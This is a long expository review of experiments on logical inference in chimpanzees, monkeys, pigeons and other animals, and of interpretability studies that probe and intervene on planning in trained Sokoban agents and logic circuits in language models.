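This calculation assumes that an infant whose guess is wrong might make the same guess again. An infant who always switched to the other object after a wrong guess would be right every time. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess this way without representing the set of alternatives, which would amount to having "or". If they are right, the disagreement is partly about how much a guesser must already know to correct a guess.

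### Probabilities on a map

Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, takes his alternative to deduction from robotics. An animal could have something like a map of its surroundings and keep track of how likely its goal is to be at each place on it. If exactly one of two cups contains food, finding that A is empty changes the probability of B as follows:

P(B given not A) = P(B) / (1 − P(A)).

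If each cup started with a probability of one half, B's probability rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. The animal reaches the right answer by updating the probability it assigns to each cup, without having a thought of the form "A or B".

Rescorla's process gives the same answer as logic when the evidence is perfect, but a less certain one when it isn't. If the animal would overlook food in a cup one time in ten, then finding nothing in A raises the probability of B from 50 per cent to only 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. An experimenter can't identify this process just by making the evidence less reliable and seeing whether the animal becomes less confident, because an animal reasoning deductively should also become less confident in B when it is less sure of "not A".

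Engelmann and colleagues like this explanation because it accounts for the difference between the four-cup test and its control. In the test, seeing an empty cup raises the probability that its partner holds the reward to 1, but in the control it raises the probability equally for the other three cups. Their main objection is that the explanation doesn't predict that the chimpanzees would choose the sure cup about half the time.

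A chimpanzee that tracks each cup's chance of containing food might pick each cup in proportion to that chance, a pattern called probability matching. With three cups, the chances are 1, one half and one half, so it would pick the sure cup half the time. With four cups, one of them shown to be empty, the chances for the other three are the same. After the loss of a reward, they are 0, one half and one half, so the chimpanzee would always switch pairs. The guessing theory makes exactly the same predictions, so the cup tests alone can't show whether a chimpanzee is guessing or matching probabilities.

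Engelmann and colleagues also object that chimpanzees in the three-tube experiment usually checked the last tube even though the first two were empty. This counts equally against deduction, because a chimpanzee that had deduced the answer would be just as certain about the last tube. To explain the checking, either account would have to add that the chimpanzees were unsure of what they had seen or had a habit of looking.

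Other experiments do separate guessing from tracking probabilities. Hanus and Call found that chimpanzees preferred a single cup that contained food to a group of six cups, only one of which did. A subject that makes one guess about where each reward is should have had no preference, while one that tracks probabilities should prefer the single cup. Engelmann and colleagues (2021) found that chimpanzees searching for one piece of food acted to keep both possible hiding places within reach, but only if they hadn't seen where the food went. A chimpanzee that treated its guess as a fact would have had no reason to keep the other place within reach. But the chimpanzees might have been putting off the guess until they could look.

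### Would a chimpanzee bet on it?

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) asked chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo to bet on their choices. A chimpanzee chose between two cups, one with a grape under it. Before the chimpanzee could have what was under the chosen cup, the experimenter offered it half a grape instead. In some trials the chimpanzee had seen where the grape went, and in others a screen had blocked its view.

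All nine chimpanzees gave up their cup for the half grape more often when a screen had kept them from seeing where the whole grape went. Their individual rates averaged 53 per cent with the screen and 11 per cent without it. A certain half grape is worth the same on average as an even chance of a whole one, so we would expect an animal that treats its guess as an even chance to take each option about half the time. If it had treated the guess as a fact, it should have kept its cup as often as when it had seen the grape.

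The chimpanzees might have been reacting to the screen, or might have had a weaker impression of a grape they hadn't seen. Jones and Call therefore used a screen every time and varied the number of cups behind it. Ten chimpanzees took the half grape about 37 per cent of the time with two cups and about 11 per cent with one. This also counts against another explanation that Engelmann and colleagues had suggested, that chimpanzees remember only a general area for each reward ("food here, food there"), because they should then treat one cup and a pair of cups as equally good bets.

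Jones and Call also ran a test in which the chimpanzees saw what was under the cup they had not chosen. If that cup was empty, the grape had to be under the chosen one, and if it had the grape, the chosen one had to be empty. In the first version, the chimpanzees did not differ statistically significantly between the two cases in how often they took the half grape, although one chimpanzee, Velu, answered correctly on all 24 trials. A year later the experimenters put the half grape in a separate place and made the same hand movements whether or not there was a grape to remove. Nine chimpanzees then took the half grape on about 13 per cent of trials when the other cup was empty and 71 per cent when it had contained the grape.

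The first number is more interesting, since a chimpanzee that had seen a grape leave might take the half grape simply because it was the only food left. When the other cup was empty, the chimpanzees kept their cup much more often than in the experiments in which they learned nothing about the other cup. Ruling out one cup apparently made them more confident in the other, which is the change that Mody and Carey were looking for. The comparison is imperfect because the layouts differed and the experiments were about six months to a year apart.

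Jones and Call accept that their chimpanzees could have been adjusting probabilities. This may differ less from a disjunctive syllogism than it seems to. An updating process of the kind Rescorla describes starts with two open possibilities, excludes one and arrives at the other. These states correspond to "A or B", "not A" and "B", so by the standard of Clift and colleagues the process could contain a homomorphic image of the inference. That image would still be domain-specific if the process worked only for places on a map. It would be better evidence of logic if an animal also eliminated alternatives about other things, such as which food someone had taken or which of two tools was broken.

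*A Continuity in Logical Development* (2024) argues that toddlers' disjunctive inference is domain-general. A toddler who hears that a ball is not in a bucket may only have learned to avoid the bucket, so the study looks for the same behavioural sign of elimination, a second look at the rejected option, in different kinds of problem.

### Did the three-cup test ask for the wrong thing?

Engelmann and colleagues took the low score with three cups as a reason to doubt that chimpanzees solve the two-cup test by logic. Melis objects that the three-cup test gives the chimpanzee no option to eliminate. It knows that there is food in A and in either B or C, so to choose A it must compare a certain reward with two uncertain ones, which is a judgement about probability. He adds that if beginners in logic did badly on a university-level exam, nobody would conclude that they hadn't used deduction to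 solve easy problems.

The results with four cups strengthen his objection. With four cups, a chimpanzee has to infer that the food is in B and then prefer B to the uncertain cups. With three, it needs only the preference. Chimpanzees chose the sure cup 51 per cent of the time with three cups and 48 per cent with four. Mody and Carey used a similar comparison to argue that older children were making a deduction. By the same reasoning, the chimpanzees' main difficulty was preferring a sure reward, and they may have treated a cup they had inferred to be full much like one they had seen someone fill. But the guessing theory also predicts equal scores, so the comparison supports the inference only if the wagering experiments really are evidence against guessing.

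Melis also questions setting the chance level at 50 per cent when there were three cups. Engelmann and colleagues chose it to exclude subjects that pick one side at random or make a guess for each reward. The chance level matters a lot when judging a single chimpanzee. A few chose the sure cup about 75 per cent of the time, or 9 times in 12. A chimpanzee with an even chance on each trial would do at least that well about 7 per cent of the time, but one choosing at random from three cups would do so only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Such a score is therefore strong evidence against random choice among the cups, but only weak evidence against guessing for each reward. Melis recommends paying more attention to individuals, since some animals may be able to do what most can't.

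To check whether the tests were too demanding, Engelmann and colleagues gave eight chimpanzees an easier version with four cups close together, in which the empty cup stayed open as a reminder. The chimpanzees chose the cup paired with it only 48 per cent of the time. Forgetting which cup was empty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the easier version still required them to keep track of two rewards and prefer the sure one.

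Jones and Call's 2025 study shows why a high individual score also needs checking. They tested 19 great apes of four species, giving most of them 32 trials in which the experimenter opened the first cup and 32 in which the ape did. One orangutan did very well when she opened the first cup herself, switching pairs on only 8 per cent of trials after finding nothing and on 90 per cent after finding food. But she could have done this by following the rule "stay after a loss, switch after a win", which works whenever each pair contains one reward.

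The experimenters then added trials in which both rewards went into the same pair, so the right response was to stay after finding food and switch after finding none. The orangutan and the best gorilla both made some of the mistakes that the fixed rule would produce. As a group, the 15 apes in this experiment responded to where the food had gone, but on the ordinary trials they no longer adjusted reliably to what was in the first cup. An ape that applies the inference flexibly should pass, and none of them clearly did. Jones and Call conclude that the four-cup test is beyond great apes' powers of reasoning, but allow that mixing the two kinds of trial may have overloaded them.

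### When the evidence turns out to be bad

In all these experiments the animal can take "not A" for granted, because it has just looked into the cup. In an argument, an opponent might challenge this premise. *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (Schleihauf and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to such a challenge. The experimenters gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one of two boxes and let them choose. They then gave them evidence for the other box and let them choose again. The evidence could be strong, such as a view of the food through a window, or weak, such as a rattle when the experimenter shook the box. The chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when the new evidence was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker.

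The chimpanzees might have learned to trust sight over sound without considering what either was evidence for. In the final experiment, the researchers undermined evidence the chimpanzees already had, for example by revealing that a stone in the box could have made the rattling noise, or that what looked like food was only a picture. The chimpanzees took this into account when they chose again. The stone removes a reason for thinking the food is in that box without being evidence that it is in the other, so the chimpanzees seem to have connected the noise with what might have caused it. Melis and Monsó proposed this kind of response as a sign that an animal is assessing its evidence.

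The chimpanzees were deciding whether to keep a belief, which Harman would call reasoning rather than logic. This is similar to answering a refuter who asks "how do you know?", but it isn't a move in Lorenzen's game, where nobody can challenge an atomic sentence such as "the food is in the left box". The chimpanzees also did not need a disjunctive syllogism to use the evidence, since it pointed directly to a box.

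An experimenter could combine this method with Jones and Call's bets. A chimpanzee chooses cup B, sees that cup A looks empty, and turns down half a grape. The experimenter then reveals that A has a false bottom that could be hiding the grape. According to Melis, someone who learns that a premise is doubtful should give up a conclusion based on it, unless there is other evidence for the conclusion. If the chimpanzee was confident in B because A looked empty, it should now be more willing to take the half grape, although nothing about B has changed. A chimpanzee that was only avoiding an empty cup might become interested in A again, but it would have no reason to value B any less.

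## Do animals that order items in a series reason about the order?

A young male rhesus monkey leaves his mother's group and later has to join another. Every animal there has a rank, and a newcomer who challenges the wrong one risks a fight. A group of 20 contains 190 pairs, far too many to learn by watching each pair meet. But if he sees A dominate B and B dominate C, he could work out that A dominates C. This is called transitive inference. Paxton (2012), in *Evolution of social cognition and the cognitive bases of transitive inference*, suggests that the need to learn rankings quickly and safely may have favoured monkeys that could make such inferences.

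The inference is valid only with the further premise that the relation is transitive. "Older than" is transitive, but "beats" in rock-paper-scissors isn't. A laboratory animal's training doesn't guarantee that the relation is transitive, so an animal that extends an order to new pairs is assuming that it is.

### The five-item test

The usual test was first developed for children. Jean Piaget had found that only children over about seven could consistently solve such problems in words. Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children were just forgetting the premises, so in 1971 they drilled children on pairs of coloured rods until the children knew which rod in each pair was longer. Even four-year-olds then passed. In 1977 McGonigle and Chalmers adapted the method for squirrel monkeys, using coloured tins.

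In the animal version, the subject sees two items at a time and gets food only for choosing the right one. It learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, where the letters stand for arbitrary pictures or objects. The experimenter then shows the animal B and D together for the first time, usually without rewarding either choice.

A test pair that included A or E would not show whether the animal reasons about the order. Choosing A is always rewarded and choosing E never is, so an animal could choose A over anything, and anything over E, from its experience of that one item. B and D are each rewarded in one training pair and not in the other. A series needs at least five items to provide a new pair without its first or last item.

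Of the six pigeons in *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons* (von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues, 1991), two failed to learn the pairs and the other four chose B over D on 87.5 per cent of tests. Paxton's 12 rhesus monkeys learned lists of seven items. On new pairs that included neither end of the list, they chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Hens found a list of six harder. In *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*, all four birds reliably chose B over E, but only two reliably chose B over D and only one reliably chose C over E.

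Paxton also describes an experiment with cichlid fish, which prefer the company of lower-ranking individuals. The fish watched four contests that together implied a ranking, then approached the lower-ranking fish, although nobody had fed them for choosing it. Insects are a more doubtful case. Honey bees that had learned a series of smells chose by how strongly each smell was linked to reward, according to *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*.

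### How B can beat D without an inference

Von Fersen and colleagues didn't think that their pigeons had reasoned. They proposed that an item gains value from the food it brings, and also picks up some of the value of the item that beats it, because the two appear side by side. They called this value transfer theory. Let R be an item's direct value and a the share that transfers. The total value is then

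V(item) = R(item) + a × V(the item that beats it).

Suppose an item that always pays has a direct value of 1, one that pays half the time has 0.5, one that never pays has 0, and a fifth of the value transfers:

| Item | Direct value | Value gained from the item above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.13 | 0.63 |
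| E | 0 | 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.13 | 0.13 |

B has more value than D because B was presented alongside A, and choosing A is always rewarded. A pigeon that picks the more valuable item will choose B over D without needing to know that C comes between them.

The theory also predicts that adding a new item at each end of the list will make the pigeons worse at D–E, a pair they have practised for months. D and E initially differ by 0.50, so the pair should be easy. Once the new items are added, choosing E is rewarded half the time and the difference shrinks to about 0.0005. The pigeons did get worse, and D–E became their worst pair. A–B, now second from the top, stayed easier than D–E, now second from the bottom. A bird with an evenly spaced mental list would have no reason to treat the two ends differently.

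The tiny differences are also a problem for the theory. In the longer list, it predicts that the values of C and E differ by only 0.003, and no choice of a raises this above 0.01. Yet four birds, each tested on six new pairs, performed reliably above chance in 17 of the 24 cases. The theory can explain this only if pigeons are extremely sensitive to small differences in value.

Mistakes during training are a simpler way for the values of B and D to differ. Choosing B and choosing D lead to food equally often only if the animal always chooses correctly. If it makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others, it will have collected different amounts of food from B and D by the time of the test. *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance* found that a standard model of learning from reward could reproduce every transitive inference result published at the time, though it needed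 an extension to handle some other tests.

Von Fersen and colleagues also suggested that monkeys and people solve the task in the same way as pigeons, because their results look similar. Like a common reading of Morgan's canon, this assumes that a low-level explanation that is good enough for one species is good enough for the others. Lazareva, Paxton Gazes and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Associative models fail to characterize transitive inference performance in rhesus monkeys* by fitting reward-based models to each monkey's actual training record. The better of the two models came from a family that had described pigeons reasonably well. It predicted that the monkeys would do worse than chance on new pairs from the middle of the list, but they did much better than chance.

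### Distant items are easier

An animal could also solve the problem by recalling the trained pairs and linking them, which most people would call reasoning. It would need two pairs, B–C and C–D, to compare B with D, and four pairs to compare B with F. If it recalled each pair correctly 90 per cent of the time, it would recall both pairs on 81 per cent of trials, but all four on only 66 per cent.

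Monkeys are more accurate, and often faster, when the two items are further apart in the series. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. It is strong evidence against the idea that the animal works through a chain of premises when it sees a new pair, because a longer chain should take more time and produce more errors. The effect fits an animal that has already placed the items along something like a line and compares their positions, because positions that are far apart are easier to tell apart.

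Reward values could in principle produce the effect, since they also put items on a scale. But the model that Lazareva and colleagues fitted predicted that their monkeys would do worse on items further apart in the series. *Learned Representation of Implied Serial Order in Posterior Parietal Cortex* adds some evidence from the brain, reporting neurons in monkeys whose firing varied with the relative ranks of the two pictures on the screen.

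### Making the wrong item pay

The most direct way to test whether an animal chooses by value or by order is to make the two favour different items. For example, experimenters can give the animal many extra rewarded trials with D and E, so that D has brought it far more food than B. An animal that chooses by value should then pick D over B.

Lazareva and colleagues report that some pigeons switch to D after this treatment, while others go on choosing B. The two groups also seem to differ in how brain damage affects them. According to *relational learning*, a page from Lazareva's laboratory at Drake University, damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, impaired only the pigeons that weren't relying on reward. Averaging the results of all the pigeons would have hidden these differences. In monkeys, *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*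 found that extra trials with the last pair did not disrupt the order.

Paxton points out a weakness in this method. In standard models of learning, an item's value levels off once the animal has learned what to expect, so hundreds of extra trials may hardly change it. She changed the size of the reward instead. In one list, the monkeys earned two pellets for correct choices of A, B or C and one for D, E or F, so the higher-ranked items were also worth more. In another list, she reversed the rewards. The monkeys reached at least 85 per cent accuracy on the trained pairs in both lists. On new pairs whose members had earned different amounts, such as B and D, they chose the higher-ranked item 90 per cent of the time in the first list but only 37 per cent in the second, so a big enough reward evidently overrides the order.

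Order still affected the monkeys' choices, though. In the second list, they chose correctly on 76 per cent of new pairs whose items had earned the same amount, such as D and F.

In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019) increased the conflict between reward and order. A correct choice of A earned one drop of water, B two drops, and so on up to six for F. During training on neighbouring pairs, B was therefore worth one drop on average and D two. After training, they showed four monkeys all 21 pairs and went on rewarding correct choices. The monkeys did clearly better in this phase than programs that learned only from reward, which never exceeded 60 per cent accuracy, even after almost 2,000 trials.

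This shows that the monkeys were learning something other than how much reward each picture brought. It is weaker evidence of inference, because they were getting feedback on the new pairs. When a new middle pair first appeared, their choices were close to chance, although there were few such trials and a statistical estimate based on all the data was more favourable. As in Paxton's experiment, monkeys meeting B and D for the first time did not reliably choose B if D had brought twice as much reward. Jensen and colleagues conclude that a reward system and an ordering system work side by side, but they don't claim that monkeys use formal logic.

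### Joining two lists

Suppose a monkey learns two separate lists, A to E and F to J. This training doesn't establish whether D ranks above G. *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* explains that monkeys carry ranks across lists, so the monkey would tend to choose G, the second item in its list, over D, the fourth in its own. But if the experimenter then teaches the monkey that E ranks above F, every item in the first list ranks above every item in the second, and the preference should reverse. In experiments by Treichler and colleagues, monkeys behaved as if they had joined the lists in this way.

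This looks like the common cause that Davies's test for tacit rules requires, since one new fact changes the animal's choices about many items that weren't on the screen. Paxton found the same with two lists of seven, A to G and H to N. Her monkeys did not join the lists instantly, as they made an average of 94 errors before they learned to choose G over H. They then practised all the trained pairs together before the test.

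Researchers had regarded list joining as nearly decisive evidence against reward-based explanations. When Lazareva and colleagues fitted their model to these monkeys, however, it predicted their choices between items from different lists quite well. G had never been rewarded in its original list, so its value was low. For the model to choose G over H, H's value had to fall even lower, and many items in the second list ended up with lower values than those in the first. The model also predicted that the monkeys would lose their knowledge of the order within the second list, but they kept it. The best evidence for an ordered representation therefore came from pairs within the second list, which were not the experiment's main focus.

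An earlier experiment tested whether monkeys could use an order they had learned in a different task. Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, taught monkeys to touch all the pictures on a screen in the right order, with a reward only at the end. The monkeys then did better from the start when they had to choose between two of the pictures. If each picture's value came from how soon food followed it, they should have preferred the later picture, which was the wrong one.

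### What networks learn from neighbouring pairs

Even a simple neural network can produce this behaviour. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) analyses a learner that receives two items and must output a positive number if the first ranks higher. In one extreme case, the learner can only give each item a score and subtract one score from the other. If it has learned that B − C = 1 and C − D = 1, then B − D must be 2. It gets this new pair right because numbers are transitive, and the larger difference also explains why items further apart are easier to compare. In the other extreme case, the learner stores a separate answer for each pair, like a lookup table. It learns the trained pairs perfectly but has no entry for B and D.

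Ordinary networks come somewhere in between, which may help to explain an odd result with the pigeons. Von Fersen and colleagues closed their list of seven into a loop by teaching the birds that the last item beat the first. Two birds managed to learn all the pairs, but on new pairs they chose at random. In a loop every item has the same position, so scores cannot separate them and only memory for particular pairs is left. (Value transfer theory predicts equal values for the same reason. A bird that reasoned well would have no grounds for a preference either, so this result doesn't tell us much about which kind of bird it was.)

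How a network gets information also affects what it learns. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on lists of seven images. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the networks had to store it in their weights. Although trained only on neighbouring pairs, they got new pairs right at every distance and did better on more distant ones, as monkeys do.

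Other networks saw a new order each time, with the neighbouring pairs and their answers in the input. They learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. They did very well on neighbouring pairs but showed no transitive inference on new ones, except pairs with an end item. The same kind of network learned to handle new pairs when its training included some. Practice at fitting straight lines to data also led to transitive choices, this time with the distance effect. Training on neighbouring pairs rewards copying and ranking equally, so the learner's previous experience and the way it represents the items determine which one it uses.

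Geerts and colleagues found a related effect in seven language models limited to answering "yes" or "no". Prompts to imagine the items on a number line helped more than prompts to imagine a circle, except in the smallest model. The difference was greatest when the order in the question contradicted what the models had learned in training, for example by ranking goldfish as bigger than whales.

Neural networks can also join two ordered lists into one. In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, networks that adjust their own connections during the task were given ten trials on one list of four items, ten on another, and four on a pair linking the two. They then ordered items across both lists, but did badly on pairs next to the link, as monkeys also do. The networks had already practised on many other lists, and practice on each list ended with new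 pairs, so training had rewarded them for treating the items as ordered.

### An order on a line is only part of the logic

If an animal chooses B over D, shows the distance effect and partly resists misleading rewards, that is good evidence that it implicitly gives each item a position on a scale and chooses the higher one. This compact strategy works even for pairs the animal has never seen. But the animal need never infer "B ranks above D" from "B ranks above C" and "C ranks above D", because the order of positions on a scale is already transitive.

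An animal that reasons about the order should differ from one that only compares positions when the premises leave a question open. Before the monkeys learn the linking pair, nothing follows about D and G, and a careful reasoner would notice this. An animal that compares positions would still prefer one of them, as monkeys seem to. In a forced choice, though, this preference may just be a sensible guess. An experimenter could test this by also offering a small but certain reward, as Jones and Call did with chimpanzees. A monkey that distinguishes a conclusion from a guess should take the small reward more often when the choice is between D and G than when it is between B and D, which are also two ranks apart.

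Branching orders raise the same difficulty, because a single line can't represent the lack of order between items on different branches. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) tested Transformers on such orders. Those that answered directly got much worse as the number of branches grew, while those that wrote out intermediate steps stayed accurate.

Animals also have trouble when the relation is matching instead of ranking. In Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*, Lazareva describes a task in which an animal learns that a white triangle goes with a red square and that the red square goes with a white cross. It then has to choose what goes with the triangle. Species that do well with ranked lists often fail to choose the cross. The premises are linked in much the same way in both tasks, but the matching task has no higher or lower item to choose, so a scale of positions doesn't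 help.

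## Can a logical strategy be found inside a trained agent?

A monkey that ranks pictures on a scale may make the same choices as one that links premises, and researchers can record only a small part of its brain activity. In a trained agent, they can record all of the network's activity. Each time the network picks a move from a picture of the board, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. These change with the situation, while the network's weights are fixed after training, so an agent that keeps track of the alternatives it has ruled out must carry that information somewhere in its activations.

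Clift and colleagues examined attention in bridge BoxWorld, but their results were inconclusive. Researchers have since learned much more about agents that play a different puzzle, Sokoban. Their tools can change a network's activity as well as observe it.

### Probes, interventions and causal abstraction

A probe is a small classifier that reads a quantity from a network's activations. Suppose an agent looks for a target in two corridors, and an experimenter wants to know whether it registers that the left one is empty. The experimenter runs the agent through many mazes, saves the activations each time the agent has looked left, and labels each record "empty" or "not empty". The experimenter then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations and tests it on new mazes. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and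 pick the answer with the highest sum. A more powerful classifier might itself compute that the corridor is empty from any traces of the picture that remain in the activations.

A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe detects. The activations may encode that the left corridor is empty only because the network has processed a picture of it, while the agent's choice depends on a patch of colour near the target. To find out, the experimenter can change the activations so that the probe reads "not empty", leaving everything else alone. If the agent now goes left, the information probably matters to its choice. If it still goes right, either the agent doesn't use the information or the probe has found a copy that doesn't affect the choice.

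Causal abstraction applies the same idea to a whole strategy. The experimenter writes the strategy as an algorithm with named variables. For the corridors, the algorithm might store the corridor it has ruled out as X and then choose the other one. In one maze the left corridor is empty and the agent goes right. In another the right corridor is empty and it goes left. The experimenter then reruns the agent in the first maze, but replaces the activations thought to hold X with those from the second. If the agent uses this strategy, it should now go left, as the algorithm would, even though it has just seen that the left corridor is empty. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the agent and the algorithm make the same choice.

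This gives practical meaning to the homomorphic image that Clift and colleagues wanted to find. On the small BoxWorld board, their strategy needs one variable for the source (boxes 1 and 3) and one for the sink (boxes 2 and 3). Box 3 is in both pairs, so it is the bridge. If an experimenter swapped in the activations for a source of boxes 1 and 2 from another board, box 2 would become the bridge, and the agent should avoid it and treat box 3 as safe. An agent that only counted colours would have no activations for a source, so the experimenter would have nothing to swap.

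### Time to think in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced the best-studied Sokoban agent. "Model-free" means that the designers gave the agent no model of the game for trying out moves in advance. The agent's network has a grid of cells that matches the squares of the board, and the network runs its computation three times before each move.

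Guez and colleagues argued from the agent's behaviour that it had learned to plan anyway. It did well at Sokoban, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels when they added thinking steps, in which they showed it the same board again and ignored the move it picked.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained an agent of the same design and found that six thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. On the levels it could solve only with these extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

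The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lost it 0.1 points. Forcing it to take six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. The circles therefore seem to have been useful mainly because they gave the agent time. This is strong behavioural evidence that the agent computes something that takes time and affects later moves, but it doesn't show that the agent is computing a plan.

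### A plan that experimenters can change

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The researchers would therefore also need to find these three things.

They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer of the network, and did far better than a probe that used the square's raw contents. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the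 boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. They also became more accurate during thinking steps.

To check whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They made 25 levels in which the agent had to walk to the boxes and 25 in which it had to push one box some distance, and turned and reflected each to get 200 of each type. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the success rates in per cent:

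| Layer changed | Agent's walk: probe's pattern | Agent's walk: random pattern | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Disturbing the activations with random patterns sent the agent the long way in up to a third of cases, so a 30 per cent success rate with the probe's patterns would not have shown that those patterns had any particular effect. The probe's patterns did much better than the random ones, except on the box's route in the first layer, where the difference was modest.

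Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 experiments used ordinary hard levels and tried to change single moves. Their results illustrate the gap between reading information and showing that an agent uses it. They scored their probes by F1, which is 100 for a perfect probe and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The probe for box directions scored 86.4, and interventions with it changed the agent's action as intended 49.3 per cent of the time. The probe for the agent's own direction scored a respectable 72.3, but interventions with it worked only 7.1 per cent of the time. (If an intervention counted as a success when any of the alternative directions worked, the rates were 82.5 and 20.7 per cent.)

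The low success rate for the agent's own movements was partly due to the probe, so it doesn't show that the agent hardly uses a plan for them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network without probes, inspecting its activations one channel at a time. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that each layer keeps for every square. When they changed the channels that tracked the agent's movements, the success rate on the more generous count rose from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent. The probe had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with these. They explain that the rate is still not high because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. That may also be why Bush and colleagues did so well in levels where the agent could walk freely to the boxes.

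### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers as path channels, which hold the future movements of boxes or the agent. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. To test the classification, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 points, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

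They could then read part of the method from the weights:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by starting short pieces of route next to them.
2. Others extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They prefer to continue straight and turn mainly when they can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights that extend a route carry these values back along it, so a blocked route fades from its far end.
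4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers disabled the weights responsible for the last step. From what they had learned, the researchers also predicted that the agent, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, would fail to complete long routes on a much larger board because the routes would fade first. Making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level. Four other networks, trained separately, contained the same kinds of mechanism.

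This finding goes further than Richens and colleagues' theorem, which did not establish whether an agent uses its model of the world. Here, the weights that extend a route encode where a box will be after a push, and the agent relies on them to choose its moves.

The agent's preference for short routes is a good example of an implicit strategy. No activation seems to measure route length. Routes grow at a fixed speed, so a short one usually connects first and suppresses the others. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

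It is less clear whether the agent searches, meaning that it generates several plans, estimates how good each one is and picks the best. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that it did not, because they could not find an estimate of a plan's value. In 2025 they found competing routes and argued that a route's strength works somewhat like that estimate.

### Is planning a kind of inference?

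As in BoxWorld, an observer can turn any solved level into a proof, so solving one is weak evidence of inference. The way the network drops a blocked route is better evidence. Suppose a box can reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right, and a wall blocks the first route. The negative value at the wall spreads back along that route, the network's plan to use it weakens, and the second route is no longer suppressed. Like Rescorla's updating of probabilities, this may be a rough version of a disjunctive syllogism.

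However, the same mechanism also settles on one route when both are open and one is slightly stronger. Neither A nor B follows from "A or B" alone, so the network has then made a choice without drawing a conclusion. An experimenter could look for activations that differ depending on whether a route was chosen because the other was blocked or because it was slightly stronger. If there were none, the network would be treating conclusions and preferences alike, as a monkey might when it prefers one of two pictures from unlinked lists.

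The rules are also about moving things one square up, down, left or right. The 40 by 40 level shows that they don't depend on board size, but not that they would work for anything other than routes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent that plays a version of Pac-Man, but that agent is a separately trained network. The Sokoban agent is therefore a convincing example of planning, with one part that resembles elimination, but a poor example of logic in the sense of rules that are independent of the game.

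### Circuits for propositional logic

Language models can attempt explicit logic problems, such as deciding whether B is true given "if A then B" and "A". *A Implies B* (2024) analyses how models with up to 27 billion weights solve a standard problem in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It looks for a circuit, which is a set of the network's components and the paths by which information flows between them, and for the distinct role of each group of components. For example, one group might find the rule that mentions B, and another might check whether A is true.

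A circuit like this would be closer to what Clift and colleagues had in mind than a route across a board, because the problem has no subject matter beyond the logical words. But the experimenter would still have to check that the same components produce the answer when the sentences are about cups or diagnoses, and when the inference is different.

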